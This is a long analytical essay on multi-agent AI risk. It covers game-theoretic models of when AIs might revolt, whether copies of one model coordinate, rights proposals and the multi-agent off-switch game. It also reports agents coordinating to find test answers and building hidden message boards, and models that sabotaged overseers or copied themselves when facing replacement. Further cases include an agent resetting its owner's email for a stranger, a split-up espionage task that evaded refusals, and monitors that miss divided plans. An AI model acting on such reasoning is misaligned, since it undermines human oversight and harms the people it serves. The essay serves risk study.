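An attack can also be catastrophic without taking control of the world. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) uses the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to threaten society with catastrophe. An AI that turned on its makers might seek only more autonomy, or protection from stronger AIs, and still kill hundreds of millions of people by acting too early.

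### Why one system probably couldn't do it alone

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that one project could get far enough ahead to gain such an advantage without a sudden jump, as long as it kept its discoveries secret. During the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage.

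If AI progress stalled, the same reasoning suggests that a lead would give a project little advantage. If progress were no faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a project would need to be 30 years ahead to take control alone, but the makers of open-weight models would probably catch up within a year. A takeover would then have to involve many systems at once.

Sotala describes two ways many human-level systems could take control together. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) includes a gradual route, in which AI makes up more and more of the economy and people hand over control. It adds that AIs which gained power this way might later find a way to gain much more. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) also considers collective takeoffs, in which AIs become powerful as a group, for example by trading with one another.

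In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky argues that human-level AIs could take control together if there were enough of them. Several hundred million AIs with ordinary human skills could earn money, do research and design weapons, all faster than people.

People could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects the AIs to prepare for this by finding human allies to rent buildings and computers for them, or by making a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work. They would mostly behave well until they saw a real chance of taking control, much as a population avoids hopeless uprisings.

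Karnofsky responds to the common objection that many companies and governments would have AI and could check each other. He argues that if the AIs are willing to side with each other against people, the outcome depends on the total strength of each side. This is correct, but his essay doesn't argue that AIs would be willing. It assumes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate against them. A billion workers may never overthrow their employers even if together they could, for reasons that also apply to AI.

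### When joining a revolt would pay

Suppose an AI gets a payoff S from peace, R from joining a revolt that succeeds, and F from joining one that fails. The payoffs measure how far it achieves its goals, so the AI doesn't need to feel anything. If the revolt succeeds with probability p, the AI gains from joining when

pR + (1 − p)F > S

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and not trying at 30. It then expects to gain from trying only if its chance of success is above 0.3. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) makes the general point that an AI that would probably lose has less reason to fight as well as less chance of winning. This makes human-level systems a good deal less dangerous than a superintelligence with the same goals.

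But the chance of success, p, depends on how many other AIs join. Suppose p equals the share of all AIs that take part. An AI that expects 29% to join will stay out, and one that expects 31% will join. If all AIs have the same payoffs and expectations, either all of them revolt or none do, and a small change in their expectations can switch them from one to the other. People who judged the danger by how loyal the AIs had been so far might see nothing wrong until the switch.

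To change those expectations, somebody has to start recruiting, and any agent they approach might tell a human. If a ringleader approaches 1,000 agents and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that none does is about 37%. Training agents to report such approaches could therefore make large conspiracies very difficult, even if the agents don't report reliably.

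Revolts also have a free-rider problem. A single AI among a million hardly changes the chance of success. If it would share in the victory anyway, it does best to stay out, since it gets a payoff of 100 if the others win and 30 if they lose.

### How shared training changes the calculation

Copies of one model might not have the free-rider problem. If they all have the same goal, no copy gains by leaving the fighting to the others. They may also predict each other easily, since copies of a model often make the same choices without communicating. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker.

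If copies of one base model make up 40% of all AIs, a copy that decides on its own has to guess whether enough others will join a revolt. If all the copies decide alike, they choose between no revolt and one with a 40% chance of success. That is above the 30% threshold, so they don't need help from any other model, though they would if they made up only 20% of all AIs.

Shared training can also make all the copies loyal. Suppose each base model has a 1% chance of being disposed to revolt. In a world with thousands of unrelated models, about 1% of AIs would be disposed to revolt, far too few to reach the threshold. If everyone used the same model, there would be a 99% chance that no AI was and a 1% chance that every AI was.

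The copies also work for different people. An agent that faithfully serves a hospital gains nothing from a revolt unless the hospital does, and might report or resist one. Copies of one model fought each other over a Python program when their instructions conflicted. So copies would revolt together only if something overrode their instructions, such as a goal that training accidentally gave them all. Developers would try to remove such a goal if they knew about it, so the copies would share a reason to hide it.

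### Making peace pay

People can make a revolt less attractive by raising S, the payoff from peace. If S rises from 30 to 60, the chance of success an AI needs to justify revolting rises from 30% to 60%. If S is only 5 because the AI expects its owner to replace it next month, a 5% chance is enough. Threatening harsher punishment does little, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

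Salib and Goldstein start from this problem. A company that owns a misaligned AI wants to shut it down or retrain it, and the law is on the company's side. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, and people have a reason to attack before it does. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
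| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If both sides keep the peace, each gets 3,000. But whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack and each gets 1,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A legal right not to be shut down is the obvious remedy, but it works only if a one-sided victory is worth enough. Suppose a victory is worth 5,000, and the right gives AIs 1,500 of that when they obey and people exploit their work, leaving people with 3,500. AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone, which would get people 3,000. If a victory were worth only 3,999, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, so they would do better by leaving the AIs alone. But AIs that people left alone would do best by attacking. AIs might also doubt that people would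 keep honouring a right that costs them money.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

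This calculation treats a trade ten years from now as worth the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting future trades would generally just increase the number needed. But if an AI discounts them steeply enough, no number of trades would suffice. Suppose it makes one trade a day and loses everything if its owner replaces it. If the chance of replacement is 10% a year, its future trades are worth about 10,400 and it does better to keep the peace, but at 50% they are worth about 1,600 and it does better to attack. A stall would help, because companies would have less reason to replace their models every few months.

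Even when trade is worth more than victory, each side has to trust the other. If an AI keeps trading and people attack it, it gets nothing. If future trade is worth 10,000, the AI should keep the peace unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 83%, but if future trade is worth 5,100, a 10% chance is enough to make it attack first. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that this trust would be especially hard to build with human-level AI, because people can't easily measure what an AI can do or understand how it works.

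Rights could also backfire by letting a hostile AI save up for weapons. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as reporting what an AI uses its computing power for, and would deny AIs any right to privacy or to improve or copy themselves. The limit on copying is especially important in a world without an intelligence explosion. If an AI could spend its earnings on more copies of itself, it could grow from 20% of the AI population to 40%.

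The proposal gives a misaligned AI a reason to stay peaceful, but an AI that only wants what its owner wants has no use for property of its own. The proposal's model also treats humanity as a single player and AI as another. In a world with thousands of owners and many different AI systems, one company that cheated its AIs might make AIs elsewhere less willing to trust people, and one violent AI might lead people to cancel the rights of peaceful ones.

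### Whether many AIs are safer than one

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, argues that people are less likely to lose power in a world with many powerful AIs than in a world with one. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI takes over, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. With very many AIs, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people might survive by forming coalitions with them, as small states gain influence through alliances.

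The argument depends on the AIs being independent. With 50 unrelated AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is over 99%. If all 50 run on three base models, the chance is only 27%. The number of products on the market is therefore a poor guide to how well people are protected.

A stall strengthens Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case in another respect. They assume that the surviving AIs will eventually become superintelligent, so people would be very junior partners in any coalition. If AI stayed at human level, people would have much more to offer.

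They also model whether the first powerful AI could disable the others. It succeeds if it can prepare an attack before the next AI can prepare a defence, which requires

attack time < lag + defence time

The lag is how many days the next AI is behind the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the defence is ready on day 18 and both AIs survive. With a lag of 60 days, the attack comes first. A stall shrinks the lag, which makes it harder for one AI to defeat the rest. But even with no lag, the first to strike wins if a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack.

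Rivalry could also make AIs more aggressive towards people. Suppose an AI has a 2% chance of defeating humanity today, and this chance doubles each year. After defeating humanity, it would have to defeat its rivals, and each surviving AI would have an equal chance of winning. If the number of rivals grows by half each year, the AI improves its overall chance by waiting. If the number triples each year, its overall chance falls, so it should attack immediately, however poor the odds. Weak AIs would then have the most reason to attack early. People would probably defeat most of them and get plenty of warning, though some attacks could be very destructive. AIs might also report their rivals to gain people's trust.

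This rush to attack happens only if the AIs get almost nothing from peace. If winning is worth 100 and an attack has a 2% chance of success, attacking is worth 2 on average, so an AI that gets 30 from peace would do better not to attack. Rivalry is therefore most dangerous among AIs with all-or-nothing goals, such as turning as much of the world as possible into one product. An AI that can get much of what it wants by trading has less reason to fear a rival that also trades.

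On balance, having many different AIs probably makes a takeover less likely. But it doesn't protect people from harm when AIs fight each other, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept as a special risk of a world with many AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that failed bargaining between AI systems could, in the worst cases, cause human extinction.

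### Containing and correcting human-level systems

Mennen argues that ordinary precautions should work better without an intelligence explosion. An AI only slightly better than people would have a less decisive advantage and a higher chance of failing, so trying to contain it is worthwhile. Its abilities would grow slowly, so people could see trouble coming and do more at the last minute. It would also be worse at exploiting any difference between the goals people gave it and the goals they intended. Mennen concludes that people planning far in advance should focus more on the risk of an explosion, because the slower dangers are easier to deal with when they arrive.

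These are good reasons, but most of them apply better to one AI in a laboratory than to millions of copies in use. A developer can switch off a misaligned model on its own servers, but not open-weight copies that other people have downloaded. Switching off even a closed model might be very disruptive if hospitals and power companies relied on it, and they would rely on it more with every year of a stall. Mennen's advice to wait is risky in this case, since correcting a model is easiest before it has spread.

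Containment has also failed at least once, in the Hugging Face incident. But the agents didn't gain any lasting power, and OpenAI could study what had happened and change its safeguards. If containment failed after an intelligence explosion, developers might not get the chance to fix their safeguards and try again.

### What agents have done without permission

The Hugging Face incident is also the best evidence so far that large numbers of agents can coordinate against their developer's wishes. If each of the roughly 700 agents involved had independently had a 1% chance of alerting OpenAI, as in the recruiting example, the chance that none did would have been about 1 in 1,100. Investigators found none that did. Agents that mostly share a model may therefore all fail to report for the same reason, so a developer can't assume one of them will.

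However, the agents were looking for the answers to a test. Agents can agree on a shortcut for a task they already have much more easily than on a revolt, which would require them to keep a common goal for months despite having different employers and instructions. New beliefs also seem to spread between agents less easily than shortcuts do.

Salib and Goldstein cite older experiments in which researchers told individual models that a system with different goals would replace them. Some of the models made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable their overseers, or tried to copy themselves to another server. Each acted alone and to serve a goal in its instructions, so the experiments are weak evidence that models would take risks for one another.

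Salib and Goldstein still class today's AIs as "low-power", meaning that people can reliably control them. Nobody has yet observed AI systems with different developers and customers working together to take power from people. But if AIs were waiting for a better chance, as Karnofsky describes, they would mostly behave well until they had one. Testing how agents respond when another agent tries to recruit them would be more informative than waiting to see whether they revolt.

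## Why safe systems can make an unsafe whole

Yosarian2 thought that people would probably have to handle the risks of many AI systems differently from the risks of one. A small example is enough to show that a group of safe systems is not always safe. If it were always safe, each developer could deal with its share of the danger by improving its own product, and no different approach would be needed.

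Suppose a phone company has five AI service agents, each handling a different kind of problem. Each may give an unhappy customer up to $100 without asking anyone, and company policy limits each customer to $300 a quarter. A customer with a broken router contacts all five agents and gets $100 from each, for a total of $500. Together the agents have exceeded the company's limit by $200, even though each stayed within its own.

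A test of any one agent would have found nothing wrong. If no agent pays more than $100 at a time, neither does the group, because that rule applies to each payment separately. The $300 rule applies to a total that no single agent controls. In general, if every agent follows a rule that judges each action separately, the group follows it too. But the group can still break a rule about how actions add up or combine.

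The company could keep the total within its limit by lowering each agent's limit to $60. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that learn by trial and error. It restricts each agent to its own set of permitted actions and certifies that every combination of those actions obeys the shared rule. But with a $60 limit, a customer who deals with only one agent can't get $100 even when that would be fair. The company could instead keep a shared ledger that blocks any payment that would push the total over its limit, but both solutions require someone to design the group as well as the agents.

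### The argument that alignment is not enough

The five service agents all work for the same company, but other agents may work for principals who want different things. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its principal can't prevent conflict between those principals. Two hostile armies can still go to war even if each has a perfectly loyal AI.

They also warn that errors acceptable in one agent can compound in a network. If an order passes through 20 agents that each handle it correctly 99% of the time, about 18% of orders go wrong. A group may also be able to do things that no member could or would do alone. Anderson describes an example from the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had Claude split their operation into harmless-looking pieces, then gave the pieces to other copies of Claude, which had little reason to refuse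 if they saw only their own piece.

More reliable agents would mostly fix the compounding errors. If each agent were right 99.9% of the time, only about 2% of orders would go wrong. Reliability would help much less with the split-up attack, where each copy did its own piece well, and not at all with the two armies.

### Agents that accept correction only when alone

An agent is "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies when an agent would choose to allow this. In the game, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to either approve the action or switch the agent off.

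Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits and the human always chooses correctly, waiting is worth 10 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 6 on average. An agent that wants what the human wants, but isn't sure what that is, therefore does best by waiting.

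Waiting is less attractive if the human makes mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly how much less. They assume that the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and they use β for how error-prone the human is. The agent waits if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

With σ at 4 and β at 2, the threshold is 4. An agent that expects the action to be worth 3 will wait, but one that expects 5 will act without asking, because it thinks the human's mistakes would lose more value than the human's knowledge would add. The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that an agent can also stop being willing to wait if the game is repeated or if asking the human lowers the payoff.

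Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. Both agents choose at the same time and know each other's beliefs, and everyone receives the same payoff. The human sees the true values but sometimes chooses badly. An agent counts as individually corrigible if it would wait when the other agent is off. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither agent could do better by changing its choice alone. The group counts as corrigible if both agents waiting is a stable outcome and no stable outcome includes an agent that would rather do something other than wait.

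If the values of the two agents' actions add up, agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together. The idea of the proof is that whatever the other agent does adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so the first agent faces the same choice it would have faced alone.

But suppose the two actions are worth 2 more together than separately. Each agent would wait if it were alone, because it expects its own action to be worth 3, which is below the threshold of 4. But if each expects the other to act, its own action adds 3 + 2 = 5, so it acts too. It is therefore stable for both to act without permission. Agrawal and colleagues call the case where values add up exactly a "knife-edge", because small departures from it can break the result.

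In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example based on rivalry, where the payoffs are no longer shared. Two countries have AI systems that defend against cyberattacks, and both systems detect a threat to undersea cables. The payoffs to one country are:

| | Other system acts | Other system waits | Other system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
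| Switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system does better by waiting if the other system is off (5 versus 4), but better by acting if the other system acts (3 versus 2). Two outcomes are stable: both systems wait and get 6 each, or both act and get 3 each.

This proves joint resistance is possible, but is little evidence of how likely it is. By the definition above, a group fails if it has even one bad stable outcome, no matter how attractive the good one is. In the cable example, a system that is sure the other won't switch off should act only if it thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to act. Two systems that could reliably tell each other "I am waiting" would both wait. The danger is greatest when the systems can't communicate and their developers have told them to assume the worst about foreigners.

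The shared-payoff version also depends on human error. If the human always chose correctly, waiting would never be worse than acting, whatever the two actions were worth together.

### Office work divided among agents

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested a close version of the phone company example with real models. Each of five service agents could pay a customer up to $20 without approval, and the company's cap was $40 a quarter. A simulated customer contacted all five and didn't mention earlier payments. The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, even though every payment was within each agent's limit.

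The experiment's design made this easy. The cap was in a handbook that agents had to search, and no software enforced it. Checking past payments took six simulated minutes, while agents were supposed to close most tickets within six to ten. Customers also gave better ratings to agents that paid them. Real companies have rules and incentives like these, but the 78% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often they would have the problem.

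Ma and colleagues tested four other kinds of office work, for a total of 1,158 runs with ten models in each test. In one test, an assistant passed an employee's question to a specialist agent with access to confidential records. Information that the employee wasn't allowed to see came back in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the employee was allowed to know, but it never did. In another test, agents had to explain a service outage that their own company had caused. The false claim that an outside supplier was to blame appeared in 2 of 120 reports when it came from an intern, and in 24 of 120 when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewing agent.

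No model was the safest in all five tests, so a company couldn't have avoided these problems by choosing the right supplier. Changing how the agents worked together was much more effective. For example, Ma and colleagues changed one workflow so that agents passed the employee's permissions along with the question. After they made repairs like this to all five workflows, the original failures happened in only 3 of 100 new runs. They tested the repairs with one model and only 20 runs per workflow, and an AI auditor reported 30 other problems in the repaired runs. Still, the repairs worked without changing the models, which is good evidence that much of the fault was in how the agents were arranged.

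### When a team is less ethical than its members

A group can also behave worse than a single copy of the same model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks both to single agents and to organisations made of several copies of the same model. Ten were consulting jobs based on American enforcement actions. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that had led a real lender, Countrywide, to a $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were software projects, including a system that decides which patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

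With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations did better than single agents at the business goal but worse on ethics. People rated the ethics of a sample of 74 proposals without knowing where they came from. The single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the organisations'. Single agents refused more jobs, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap.

Shen and colleagues found two likely causes in the agents' messages. An agent with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, tended to ignore ethical questions that a single agent working on the whole problem would have considered. When an agent did raise concerns, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. Reviewers didn't help much. In a project to recommend news articles, one agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the agent reviewing the proposal approved it despite having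 written a more balanced algorithm itself.

With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the organisations' ethics penalty fell from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consulting jobs and almost disappeared in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task because single agents and organisations improved by the same amount. With OpenAI's models, organisations had a penalty in only some scenarios. Training a better model can therefore make a better team, but a developer would have to test the team to know whether it did.

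### One agent, several people

An agent can have similar problems when it deals with several people. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave AI agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and control of a virtual computer. Each agent had an owner, but for two weeks twenty researchers could talk to the agents and try to make them misbehave.

One researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account, asked her to confirm, and did it. Nobody had asked Ash's owner, and Ash lost access to its mail. In other cases, agents gave sensitive information to people who weren't their owners, believed impostors, or passed unsafe habits on to other agents.

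Shapira and colleagues were looking for possible failures, so they didn't measure how often failures occur. They also let untrusted people talk to agents directly, which the agent software's security advice warns against. But an agent that handles a business's email has to deal with strangers, and a test with one honest user can't show whether it follows instructions only from people authorized to give them.

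### The case for fixing each system

Many of these group failures began with a flaw in one agent. In one run by Ma and colleagues, the billing agent saw that payments had already reached the $40 cap and still paid $10 more. The next agent saw that the total was $50 and paid another $15. The agent Ash destroyed its owner's property because a stranger asked it to. Better training should reduce such mistakes, as it removed most of the ethics gap between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Newer models have also refused to fix prices and stopped sabotaging each other sooner.

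A well-aligned agent should also care about more than its own spending limit. A good human clerk who is allowed to pay a customer $100 will ask whether a colleague has already paid them, because the clerk knows the company wouldn't want to pay five times. An agent that understood its principal this well could foresee many group failures and warn people about them. It could also avoid harming outsiders when its principal wouldn't want them harmed.

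Societies have never depended on everyone being well-meaning. Companies employ thousands of people who would rather be paid more and work less, yet these companies use budgets, audits and contracts to make sure they still produce cars and pay their taxes. AI agents might be easier to manage than people, since they can keep complete records and a company can test the same agent a thousand times before deploying it.

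*Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, helps separate disputes about how general AIs are trained from disputes about how they are used. Its four claims about training are that training AIs together is a likely way to build general AI, that it is an especially dangerous way, that standard safety methods won't work for it, and that it makes new safety methods possible. Its four claims about use are that the first general AIs will enter a world with many others nearly as good, that people will run them in large groups, that failures of coordination among them are a major threat to human survival, and that conflict among them could cause suffering on a large scale.

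Ngo thinks all eight claims are worth investigating but doubts the one about coordination, at least for aligned AIs. One reader went further and argued that all four claims about use are matters for AI governance, which has always dealt with many actors, so alignment researchers can keep making one system safe at a time. Ngo replied that someone might trust one AI not to work against them without trusting a thousand copies of it working together. But he agreed that the disagreement was partly about words, and he edited the post.

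Ngo quotes Paul Christiano's argument that the first general AIs will have near-equals. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. If so, how AI systems treat each other would matter from the beginning, even before a stall gave followers time to catch up.

Flaws in individual agents explain much of the experimental evidence, but fixing each agent doesn't work when the agents lack information. Suppose the phone company's customer opens five chats at once. All five agents carefully check the ledger, see that the customer has received nothing, and pay $100 each. More care by each agent wouldn't have prevented this. The company needs a ledger that reserves the money as soon as one agent proposes a payment. A well-aligned agent might suggest building such a ledger, but it can't substitute for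 one.

The case is also weak when principals want different things. If an agent protects outsiders against its owner's interests, the owner may replace it with one that doesn't. The comparison with human societies also partly weakens the case, because budgets and audits are ways of managing a group. Both sides can therefore agree that safe agents are necessary and that groups need some management of their own, but they still disagree about whether the management that works for people will work for AI.

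### How experts rate the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years from late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. It counted an event as a catastrophe if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

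The five risks that experts rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Risks from interacting AI systems were not among them. Even if governments and companies took practical precautions, experts on average gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but gave only five more than 10%. Risks from interacting AI systems were not one of those five, so their average must have been between 5% and 10%.

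That is lower than the figures for the leading risks, but it is not low. Saeri and colleagues stress that the figures summarise expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. The categories may also understate multi-agent risk. If thousands of agents drove down wages or helped a few companies gain control of the economy, an expert could reasonably count that as unemployment or concentration of power rather than as multi-agent risk. Competition between developers, which tied for the highest severity score, is also a case of many actors producing a result that few of them want.

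### What carries over from one system to many

Training has to prepare an agent for the other agents it will meet. In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir compares this to keeping a child well behaved in a class of thirty instead of a class of one. An agent that is almost aligned may copy a slightly less aligned one because that one gets better results. If the other agent does the same in return, both can drift a long way from alignment without further training.

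Testing every possible group is impractical. With only ten models, there are 2,002 ways to make up a group of five agents, even if all the agents have the same instructions and tools. During a stall, the list of models would stop changing, so testers could work through the most common combinations. So far they have barely started. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent tests in developers' published model reports as of August 2026 were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic ones for Opus 5.

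Tests of single agents are a poor substitute for tests of groups. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four safety tests and found no sign that the tests ranked the models in the same order. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, the four rankings scored 0.10. If a model's result on one test is such a weak predictor of its result on another, it is probably an even weaker predictor of how the model behaves in a group.

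Similarly, someone who monitors each agent separately can miss a plan that the agents have divided among themselves, as happened in the 2025 espionage campaign. Agents may also develop ways of communicating that people can't read. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually built another.

| | What carries over | What may not carry over |
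|---|---|---|
| Training | Every copy of a model starts with the same habits, such as refusing plainly harmful requests. | Ethical concern can disappear when each agent sees only part of a job, as Shen and colleagues found. |
| Testing | If no agent makes a payment above $100, neither does the group. | Total payments, prices and the outcome of disputes depend on which other agents are present. |
| Monitoring | A monitor can still catch an agent that does something forbidden by itself. | A monitor that sees one agent at a time can miss a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps. |
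| Shutdown | A company can switch off all the copies on its own servers. | An agent that would wait for approval alone may act if it expects others to act first, as Agrawal and colleagues proved. Nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model. |

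## Rules and institutions for a world of many AI systems

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need shared systems outside themselves as well as better training. It compares them to drivers in a city, who need traffic lights, number plates and speed limits as well as driver training. The proposed systems address different harms, and many have not been built.

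### Tying agents to people

If an agent cheats a café, the café's owner needs to know whom to complain to. Chan, Wei and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to a particular agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only when necessary, such as for a court case. Each running copy of an agent would also have its own ID, and any helpers it started would be linked to it. An investigator could then piece together a harmful job that an agent had split among its helpers.

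Many other rules depend on being able to tell when several accounts belong to the same person. One person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. Similarly, a limit of one refund per customer is useless if one customer can pose as many.

*Back to the Future*, a post from NIST, the American standards agency, reports that people commonly share their own passwords with AI agents. No one can then tell from the records whether the person or the agent did something. A business can fix this for its own agents with existing standards, but it has little control over how its customers' agents identify themselves.

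An ID could also carry certificates, such as one stating which tools an agent can use. But a bad certifier can do more harm than good. The company TRUSTe claimed to verify websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, probably because dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

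Identifying the owners of AI agents does little by itself to stop the agents from colluding or fighting. It is useful mainly because it lets people apply other remedies, such as making the owner pay.

### Liability and insurance

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of destroying a client's $10,000 database, and a $50 safety check lowers that chance to 1%. The check prevents $100 of damage on average, so an agent's owner who would have to pay for the damage should buy it. But an owner with only $2,000 to lose saves $20 on average and may skip the check.

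Compulsory insurance could fix this. An insurer that expects to pay $200 in claims without the check and $100 with it can offer a $100 discount if it can verify that the firm does the check. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that insurers could also keep agents with poor safeguards out of a market by refusing to cover them. But correlated failures could bring an insurer many claims at once.

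Liability works best when it is clear who caused the harm. If 20 agents with 20 owners each contribute to a loss, a court may struggle to divide the blame. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the law already treats a company as one entity, so people can sue the company instead of each employee, and they suggest something similar for groups of agents. This approach is easy to apply to the phone company whose five agents overpaid a customer, but much harder to apply to agents that belong to rivals and never agreed to act together.

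Narayanan and Kapoor note that people can usually tell when a faulty car has caused a crash, but researchers still dispute the harms of social media. A gradual loss of human influence would also be hard to trace to a cause, so lawsuits probably wouldn't prevent it.

### Reputation and deposits

Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping a record of each agent's behaviour and quickly blocking agents that break trust. This could deter broken promises, which are a common cause of conflict. But an owner could replace a blocked agent with a fresh copy, so the record would have to cover owners too. It would also have to count threats as bad behaviour, because otherwise agents might benefit from a reputation for carrying them out.

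For important jobs, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent pay a deposit, which it forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. The deposit deters cheating if

deposit × chance of being caught > gain from cheating

If an agent can gain $500 by cheating and has a 40% chance of being caught, the deposit must be more than $1,250 to deter it. A large company can easily afford that for each agent, but a sole trader might not be able to. The overseer could also make mistakes.

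### Speed limits and automatic halts

Financial exchanges can already pause trading automatically, as one did in the 2010 flash crash. Tomašev and colleagues propose extending this to markets for AI agents. Software would first slow down particular agents or make their transactions more expensive, and in an emergency it would pause all nonessential activity.

Halts have to be automatic because people react too slowly. If a harmful behaviour starts with one agent and the number affected doubles every minute, an automatic halt after five minutes limits it to 32 agents, whereas more than 32,000 would be affected by the time a person responded after 15 minutes.

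False alarms are one drawback. If software checked a market every minute and had a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each time, it would needlessly halt the market about five times a year. Agents might also learn to stay just below the limits. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some triggers to be secret and change over time, although this makes it harder for honest firms to know what they may do.

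Chan, Wei and colleagues propose "agent channels" for settings where there is no exchange to pause. These are separate entrances to online services that a provider could close while people kept using the ordinary website. Agents would need a reason to use them, such as faster service. The proposal may be urgent because agents are getting better at using websites designed for people.

Speed limits would do little about price collusion. In the earlier model of the water shops, about 3,800 sellers could still collude if a law let them change prices only once a day.

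### A fee on a shared queue

In Anthropic's queue experiment, agents flooded a shared system with requests because each request was free and improved their chances. Anthropic didn't test charging a fee, but a simple model shows how a fee could change an agent's best choice.

Suppose ten agents want one slot, which is worth $1 to each of them. An agent's chance of getting it equals its share of all requests. If it sends x requests, the others send Y in total, and each request costs f dollars, its expected gain in dollars is

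x / (x + Y) − f × x

If f is 0, sending more requests always helps, so each agent sends as many as it can. If there is a fee, an extra request eventually costs more than it is worth. When n agents all respond to one another in this way, the best number of requests for each is

x = (n − 1) / (n² × f)

With ten agents, each would send 90 requests at a fee of a tenth of a cent, nine at one cent, and one at nine cents. Each agent still has a one in ten chance of getting the slot when the fee is higher, but the system has far fewer requests to handle. At one cent each, the 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's run would have cost about $24,000, or $205 per accepted job.

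The agents pay a total of 90 cents at each of the three fees, nearly the full value of the slot. If the operator kept this money, it would profit from keeping slots scarce. It could instead return the money to the agents in equal shares. At a one-cent fee, this would raise the number of requests per agent only from nine to ten.

A fee also favours whoever can pay more. If one of two agents values the slot at $10 and the other at $1, the first gets it ten times out of eleven. That is reasonable if the first agent's job is more urgent, but not if its owner is only richer. A limit of one request per agent would be fairer, but it would require an identity system, because otherwise one owner could start a hundred agents.

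Tomašev and colleagues propose similar charges, including a tiny tax on transactions between agents. They also suggest a fee for adding data to a shared database, which would be higher for data that mostly repeats what is already there.

### Requiring more than one model

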